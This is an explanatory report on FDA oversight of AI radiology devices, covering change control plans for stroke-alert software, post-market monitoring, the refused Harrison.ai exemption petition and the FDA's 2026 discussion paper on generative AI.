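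To pass, the software must have a 95 percent confidence interval with a low end above 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. With 150 scans that show an LVO and 150 that don't, it has to detect at least 130 of the LVOs and leave at least 130 of the other scans unflagged. It must also pass again on scans from the first brand, in case the retraining made it worse there.

If the software detects 136 LVOs, correctly ignores 133 of the other scans, and also passes the test on the first scanner brand, the company updates the label, tells its customers and turns on alerts for the new scanner. If the software detects only 128 LVOs, the company must record the failure and may not release the update. The company may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted files.

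The limit on repeats matters because each extra test gives a program another chance to pass by luck. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 80 percent has about a 2 percent chance of detecting 130 or more of 150 LVOs. If the company could try ten times with fresh scans, the chance of at least one pass would be about 20 percent.

This pass mark still allows a noticeable drop, because software that detected 90 percent of LVOs on the old scanner could pass with 87 percent on the new one. In the feeding-tube example, performance on the new machines had to be statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. That takes far more data. Suppose the plan allows sensitivity to be at most 5 points lower, and the company tests 150 LVOs on each brand. Even if the software detects exactly 90 percent on both, the confidence interval for the difference extends

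1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 150) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

in each direction, so the software fails. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the two brands are truly equal, the company would need about 565 LVOs per brand. At one LVO in ten scans, that is more than 5,600 CTAs from the new scanner alone. A company writing a plan has a clear incentive to propose the fixed minimum, and the FDA's reviewers have to decide whether it is enough.

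At least one company has retrained a product under a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, and its plan was part of its De Novo authorization. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity goals as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to show that the updated version did not perform unacceptably worse in subgroups than the previous one.

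### Changes that fall outside a plan

A plan cannot change the intended use, and the FDA says it generally should not change the indications either. In the feeding-tube example, the company finds that it can retrain the program on the same X-rays to recognize a collapsed lung with equal accuracy. The company still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs. The FDA says the maker of a skin-lesion program would also need a new submission to sell it directly to patients instead of doctors.

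A stroke alert that began to report hemorrhages, or to mark the clot on the image, would also fall outside. Adding M2 is less clear-cut. Since 2022, the indications for Viz LVO have named the arteries it analyzes, which makes the product's limits clearer but harder to change. Adding M2 would mean changing the indications, and Viz.AI would probably have to file a new 510(k).

Even a change listed in the plan can require a new submission if the company departs from the planned method. In another FDA example, the maker of a ventilator program retrains it as planned but has to use a different reference answer from the one in the protocol, so the change requires a new submission. A company that releases such an update without one is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

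A competitor that uses the software as a predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any updates made under a plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. When the agency reviews that submission, however, it does not intend to check again whether the earlier updates were adequate.

### How many devices have one

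Few companies use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had one. Innolitics counted plans for 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, or 10 percent. Its figure may be higher because companies used the plans more after the final guidance came out.

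Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024 alone, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. Their total of 168 devices also looks incomplete, because *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* gives 977 authorizations between January 2023 and June 2026, or about 279 a year.

The FDA's own records are also inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 34 radiology AI devices cleared with plans by April 2026. For nine of them, the agency's database did not match the public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand. The best estimate is probably that about one device in 20 was cleared with a plan over the three years.

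Dabek and colleagues called the low use of these plans a possible "missed opportunity" and said the barriers had not yet been identified. One reason may be that plans cover a fairly narrow range of changes. A company can already release minor fixes on its own, while additions that help sell the product, such as coverage of a new disease, usually need a 510(k) anyway. That leaves retraining and compatibility with new equipment, which a company has to predict well enough to write the tests in advance.

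### Objections to plans

Under a plan, the FDA approves the test method but does not see the results before an updated version reaches patients. A company that has spent money on retraining has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

Companies also run their own tests for an ordinary 510(k), so the plan removes only the reviewer's check of the results. In return, the company must commit to a pass mark before it knows how the new version will perform, and the FDA can require it to produce its records. Delay also has a downside, because if a hospital buys a scanner that its stroke software does not support, its patients get no alerts from that scanner until the company has permission to add it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society paper, makes this argument for AI products more generally. The FDA prefers plans to exempting such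 software from review, a position it took when it refused a petition in 2026.

The objection that hospitals cannot see what companies have promised is harder to answer. The guidance recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the plans they examined: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Of those plans, 72 percent reported all four, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In the review of radiology devices, the summaries scored an average of 5 on a stricter eight-point scale. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring, or how far performance would have to fall before the company retrained the software.

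### The January 2025 draft

Change plans cover updates that a company chooses to make. In January 2025, the FDA issued broader draft guidance on managing AI devices from design through use in hospitals. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, it contains detailed recommendations on risk assessment, data management, performance testing and plans for detecting changes in the data after a device is sold.

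The draft also covers transparency and bias, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device center, said at the time that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflects the product's intended patients. For a stroke alert, that would mean including enough older patients and scans from different hospitals, and checking whether the software misses more LVOs in some groups than in others. ContaCT's public summary omitted subgroup results, and more detailed guidance could make such omissions less likely.

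The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. On October 1, 2026, the agency moved the guidance, still a draft, to its top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version, like the draft, will consist of recommendations.

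### Watching for a decline

Locked software can become less accurate without any update. For example, if a hospital switched to a smaller dose of dye, ContaCT could measure open arteries as too short and send more false alerts.

According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after sale, adverse-event reports would not reveal this kind of gradual decline, and current rules provide no systematic response to it. The guidance on change plans does suggest that companies say how they will track diagnostic errors that do not count as adverse events, and whether they could return to an earlier version of the software. However, this guidance applies only to the few products that have a change plan.

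A single hospital network would struggle to notice a decline in the software's sensitivity. If a network sees 200 LVOs a year and sensitivity falls from 88 to 80 percent, the expected number of misses in three months rises from 6 to 10, which could easily be chance. Over a year it rises from 24 to 40, which is a fairly clear signal. A company that pooled the results of 20 such networks would expect about 67 misses a month instead of 40, and could detect the decline within weeks. To do so, it would need the radiologists' final readings, which belong to the hospitals.

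*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) opposes monitoring every AI product in this way. It proposes limiting AI-specific surveillance to devices that have unpredictable output and could do meaningful harm, and leaving the rest to the general safety rules for devices. This would spare companies and hospitals a lot of work on low-risk products, but the proposal doesn't suit a stroke alert well. A missed LVO can cause severe harm, yet a locked algorithm is predictable in the sense that it always gives the same answer for the same scan. Its accuracy can still fall when the scans change, so predictability is a poor reason to exempt it.

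In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment, due by December 1, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Its questions included what should trigger a response and who should supply the data, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how these devices perform once hospitals start using them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some think its existing powers are enough. The FDA can already attach performance and notification requirements to a change plan, but it has no comparable routine requirement for a locked stroke alert whose maker never asks to change it.

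## How much review should be required: the petition refused in 2026 and generative AI

In its last week in office, the first Trump administration proposed to let companies sell new stroke alerts without filing a 510(k). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published the plan on January 15, 2021. It covered 84 types of device, from triage software to home ventilators.

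### An exemption based on missing reports

HHS began with products for which the FDA had relaxed its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, the department counted the reports in the FDA's adverse-event database for 184 of these device types from November 2010 to November 2020. It found none for triage software and one for medical image analyzers, the category that includes mammography detection software. HHS concluded that neither needed a 510(k).

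The department also argued that review was expensive. In a 2010 survey, device companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) product to market at $31 million, including $24 million for work linked to the FDA. HHS considered that the burden would be substantial even if the companies had overstated it tenfold.

The count of zero was weak evidence, especially for triage software. The FDA created that category in February 2018, so for more than seven of the ten years there was no such product to report on. Missed clots also rarely lead to reports.

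Radiologists objected within days. The American College of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021) pointed out that HHS had not described how the FDA would ensure that the exempted products were safe and effective. Two other radiology societies sent letters of opposition, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

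Under the new administration, HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, giving their reasons in the Federal Register's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021). For 50 of the device types, HHS had considered only reports of deaths, though one of those types had 52 reports of injuries. The January notice listed one kind of oxygenator twice, both times under the wrong code. There was no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA. HHS and the FDA also noted that adverse-event reports reveal little about effectiveness, because an inaccurate reading can lead to a wrong decision without anyone reporting it.

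HHS had also ignored the four factors that the FDA has used since 1998 to decide whether a class II device needs a 510(k):

- whether the device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks
- whether the characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established
- whether users would readily detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would not materially increase the risk
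- whether changes are unlikely to put the device in a different class

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA for a narrower exemption. Its petition covered triage software, detection software, diagnosis software for suspected cancer, and software that combines detection and diagnosis. The company estimated that these categories account for about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

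Only companies that already had a clearance could use the exemption (Federal Register, 2025). A company with one clearance for triage software could sell other triage products without a 510(k). A company with one clearance in any of the other three categories could sell products in all three without a 510(k), but not triage products.

In return, the company would take on new obligations, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarized in its comments:

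- a plan for monitoring the product after sale, including its performance
- a way for hospitals to export the software's results
- instructions for use inside the software itself
- sales only to sites that train their users, who must be qualified to read the images without the software

All existing special controls would still apply, so a company would have to test each new product. But the FDA would not examine the test before the product went on sale. Viz.AI, for example, has clearances for stroke software in the triage category, so it could have started selling an appendicitis alert as soon as it judged its own test results good enough.

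Hospitals would also have lost information, because exempt products have no public 510(k) summary. A buyer can learn from Viz ICH's summary, for example, that the software is weak on one type of brain hemorrhage.

The FDA also had a deadline of around April 20, 2026, to respond to the petition. By law, an exemption petition counts as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days.

### The case for less review

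The United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, according to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company says AI helps with only about 1 percent of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and it blames regulation for the gap. Radiologists in Sydney or London can use a program that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while Harrison.ai's nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs.

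Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the petition's claim that companies often offer reduced versions of their products in the American market. If a company removes a useful finding because testing it would cost too much, American patients lose that benefit, and no adverse-event report records the loss. This unrecorded loss is the best argument for the petition, because a regulator that counts only the harm from bad products will tend to require too much testing.

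But the petition's figures do not show how much of the gap the 510(k) process causes. The American College of Radiology noted that radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating and monitoring AI, which could also slow its use. a2z Radiology AI's recent clearances for abdominal CT suggest that companies can get fairly broad products through review.

False findings add up, as they would with a2z's products, and more so in a program that looks for 100. Suppose its specificity is 99 percent for each finding and its errors are independent. The chance that it reports at least one false finding in a healthy patient is

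1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

A company could discover this problem in its own testing, but under the petition it would also decide whether the problem was acceptable.

### What the radiologists wanted

The FDA received 48 comments by Harrison.ai's count, and most opposed the petition.

The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither supported nor opposed the petition outright. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking the software from the FDA and the makers to hospitals, with no money to pay for it. Large hospitals might be able to do this work, but small practices would have to trust the makers.

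The college made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version. It wanted random audits, public summaries in place of the 510(k) summaries, and mandatory participation in an independent national registry that compares the software's performance across hospitals. The college runs such a registry and offered it as an example. It also warned that a company might get an easy product cleared just to qualify for the exemption. To prevent this, it recommended that experience with flat chest X-rays not count toward software for three-dimensional CT scans, although experience with chest CT could count toward abdominal CT.

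One of the college's suggestions would have loosened the rules. It wrote that the FDA could consider relying on standalone performance tests instead of reader studies if only doctors who can read the images unaided may use the software. Experience with mammography gives reason for caution. The radiologists in the large comparisons from 2007 and 2015 were qualified to read mammograms unaided, yet those using detection software did no better overall.

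The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that failures of radiology AI can go unnoticed, and that a company's success with one product does not show that its next one works on different images and patients. Doctors, it said, would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence." The society proposed requiring predetermined change control plans and letting hospitals as well as companies report declining performance to the FDA.

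The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit think tank, proposed the most demanding standard. In its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the center argued that accuracy on stored scans does not prove that patients benefit, and that evidence about outcomes is especially important for decisions such as stroke triage. It wanted high-stakes triage software to stay under review unless robust prospective evidence showed the software was safe and beneficial.

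This criticism of the petition is fair, but it applies equally to the existing process. The FDA authorized ContaCT without prospective evidence and has not required any for its successors. Refusing the exemption would keep the FDA's review of accuracy tests without producing the evidence the center asked for.

### The FDA's refusal

On April 1, 2026, the FDA rejected the petition in a 16-page letter. It argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The outcome had been uncertain. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that the second Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for health AI companies, and that the new head of the FDA's digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

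The FDA's central objection was that one clearance is weak evidence of how well a company will develop its next product. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey quotes the agency as writing that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the methods used to develop even the cleared device. The agency compares a device with its predicate and does not certify the company's general competence. The expertise needed, the way of collecting scans and the method of establishing the correct answers may all change with the disease. Neuroradiologists can decide whether a patient has an LVO by looking at the CTA, but the correct answer for a breast lesion may depend on a biopsy.

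For the same reason, the FDA refused to treat detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. Testing whether a program finds a lesion takes different methods from testing the score it gives to a lesion the radiologist has already selected, and a company that has done one test well may never have attempted the other.

Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. If true, this would have satisfied one of the four factors for an exemption. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. For example, when a program marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether the mark is right.

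This argument is weaker for stroke alerts, at least false ones, because a specialist who looks at the CTA can usually see that the artery is open. Missed LVOs are harder to notice.

The argument is compatible with the FDA's reasoning in 2018, when it relied on the radiologist to catch whatever ContaCT missed. A radiologist can find the clot without learning that the software missed it. The patient is then safe, but nobody has detected the fault in the software. Still, the FDA was more cautious in 2026 than in 2018.

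The petition also cited the small number of adverse events, as HHS had in 2021. The FDA answered that false positives and similar errors are not documented as adverse events. According to Aguilar, the agency added that its own reviews may have helped keep the numbers of recalls and adverse events low. That is plausible, but a low number of reports cannot show whether review is unnecessary or working well.

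Finally, the FDA objected that each company would write its own monitoring plan and decide what to do about any problems, while the agency would have no way to evaluate the plan. It called this approach "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health."

The agency suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead. But those plans generally cannot add a new disease, as Harrison.ai pointed out in its response. Adding diseases was the main thing the company wanted, so the FDA's suggestion offered it less than it may seem.

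### Every application on hold

The letter described an FDA analysis of all the 510(k)s the agency had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. According to Carey, the agency had put every one on hold, each time for reasons that included problems with the testing methods or results. In many cases, the company already had an authorization for similar software.

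When the FDA puts a review on hold, it sends the company a letter listing deficiencies, generally including at least one major issue, and pauses the review until it receives the information it asked for (FDA, *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions*, 2022). A hold is not a rejection, and all the products in the FDA's example eventually passed.

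Harrison.ai describes the same statistic slightly differently. It says the statistic covers all the 510(k)s that companies *filed* under the code, and that testing was the problem in most cases. The difference matters because filed applications include those that companies later withdrew or the FDA refused.

In either version, the statistic is good evidence that reviewers do not simply accept a company's test. It also supports the FDA's claim about experience, since companies with earlier authorizations still submitted tests that the agency found inadequate. For this type of software, review clearly involved more than a quick comparison with the predicate, even though HHS's 2021 proposal cited an old average of only 20 hours of FDA work per 510(k).

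But neither account names the code or gives the number of applications. If the FDA puts half of all 510(k)s on hold, the chance that it would hold all five applications under a code with only five is about 3 percent. The petition covered six codes, so if each had five applications, the chance that at least one code would have all of its applications held is about 17 percent. With 30 applications under the code, chance could not plausibly explain the result. The statistic also covers only one code, and there is no indication that it was one of the two for triage software.

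It is also unclear what the holds achieved. In response to a deficiency letter, a company might run a new test that reveals a dangerous weakness, or it might only explain a calculation more clearly. Harrison.ai took the statistic as a sign that the FDA expects too much evidence, while the FDA thought it showed that companies often supply too little. Deciding between these views would require knowing how often holds led to changes in the software, its label or its measured accuracy.

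Harrison.ai proposed that the FDA track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to the agency's feedback. Tracking this would be useful whichever side is right. The reviews were protecting patients if companies mostly removed findings that the software detected poorly, but they were keeping useful software off the market if companies removed accurate findings because the required study cost too much.

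Even a strict review of this kind does not show how much sooner triage software gets patients treated, which is the larger gap in the evidence. A reviewer can demand more scans, better reference answers or results by subgroup, but none of these would have shown that ContaCT's 51-minute advantage in notification would be followed by a saving of only about 10 minutes from scan to treatment in Houston.

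After the refusal, Harrison.ai endorsed two relevant proposals from the public comments. One was to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies. That would make little difference to triage products, since Viz.AI and most of its successors never had to do a reader study. The other was to count faster work as a clinical benefit in its own right, and the triage category already relies on a benefit of this kind.

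### Software that writes instead of alerting

ContaCT either sends an alert about a scan or does not, so a company can count how often it is right and wrong. Generative AI produces new content, such as the text of a radiology report. A drafted report can omit a hemorrhage, put it on the wrong side of the brain, describe one that does not exist, or mention it so vaguely that the reader ignores it. Sensitivity and specificity measure only some of these errors.

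Many generative products are built on foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied datasets and then adapt to many tasks. A product built on one does not have to be generative. If a company uses a foundation model only to flag a collapsed lung, the FDA can evaluate the product much as it did ContaCT, by comparing its alerts with expert readings. In September 2026, the agency cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model. Such a clearance covers only the uses in the product's label, even if the model might be able to do more.

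The FDA has given breakthrough designations to software that drafts radiology reports, but a designation does not permit the software's sale. Designations and clearances are easy to confuse in publicity. Harrison.ai, for example, lists three designations alongside its nine clearances.

The radiology groups had already raised the issue in their comments on the petition. The American College of Radiology did not want a clearance for a narrow, conventional program to exempt a general-purpose foundation model from review, unless the new product did a similarly specific task. RSNA acknowledged that these models can do many tasks with little extra training, but argued that each intended use can fail in its own way and so needs its own test.

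### Two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

The paper sets out a possible way to rate risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it provides information without recommending anything. At the next, its information directs someone toward a particular action. At the two highest levels, the software acts by itself, first with supervision and then without it. The second axis is how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Risk generally rises along both axes (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated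 Discussion Paper*, 2026).

The framework is meant for generative AI, which ContaCT is not, but the two axes help show what the FDA accepted in 2018. The table compares ContaCT with two hypothetical programs.

| Software | Independence | Possible result of a wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ContaCT | Directs a specialist to look at a scan | A false alert costs a few minutes. A missing alert may falsely reassure a doctor. |
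| A program that drafts a report for a radiologist to check and sign | Provides information, and may direct action if it recommends treatment | The radiologist signs a report that overlooks an LVO. |
| A program that issues reports on normal scans by itself | Acts without supervision | Nobody looks for the LVO. |

On the first axis, ContaCT belongs near the lower middle. It sends its message without anyone's approval, which is a kind of independent action, but the message only prompts a doctor to look.

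ContaCT's place on the second axis is less clear. It could rank near the top, because an untreated LVO can kill or disable a patient. But in 2018 the FDA assumed that the radiologist would find any clot the software missed, which would put ContaCT near the bottom. The rating depends on whether one considers the harm before or after other people have had a chance to prevent it. If a company may count those safeguards, it has to show that they work, which Viz.AI did not test in 2017.

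The framework may also treat software for patients more strictly. Patients are less able than doctors to recognize a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA suggests testing software before sale with a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on how doctors are trained and evaluated. According to the FDA's announcement, the company would first test the software on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm its performance clinically. Viz.AI's test on 300 stored scans resembles the benchmark stage. If the clinical stage means observing the software in use, ContaCT had no equivalent before authorization. Researchers later ran the Houston trial on their own initiative.

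The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale if companies do more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency had refused a similar proposal from Harrison.ai less than five months earlier, but Harrison.ai wanted to remove the FDA's review before sale entirely. Under the approach in the discussion paper, the agency would still evaluate the product first and could judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

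The paper's 26 questions also cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and master files for foundation models (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). With a master file, a model's developer could give the FDA confidential technical information that several device companies could refer to in their own applications. This would avoid repeated work, but each company would still need to show that its own product does its particular job.

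The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500. Commenters disagreed about how to regulate these products, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments on the petition show the same disagreement in radiology. Harrison.ai wanted companies to rely more on standalone tests and on data from hospitals abroad. RSNA wanted a separate evaluation of each intended use, while the National Center for Health Research wanted proof that patients benefit.

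Monitoring after sale could supply some of that proof. For a stroke alert, the company would need each hospital's treatment times and comparable figures from before the hospital began using the software, as well as a log of the software's messages.
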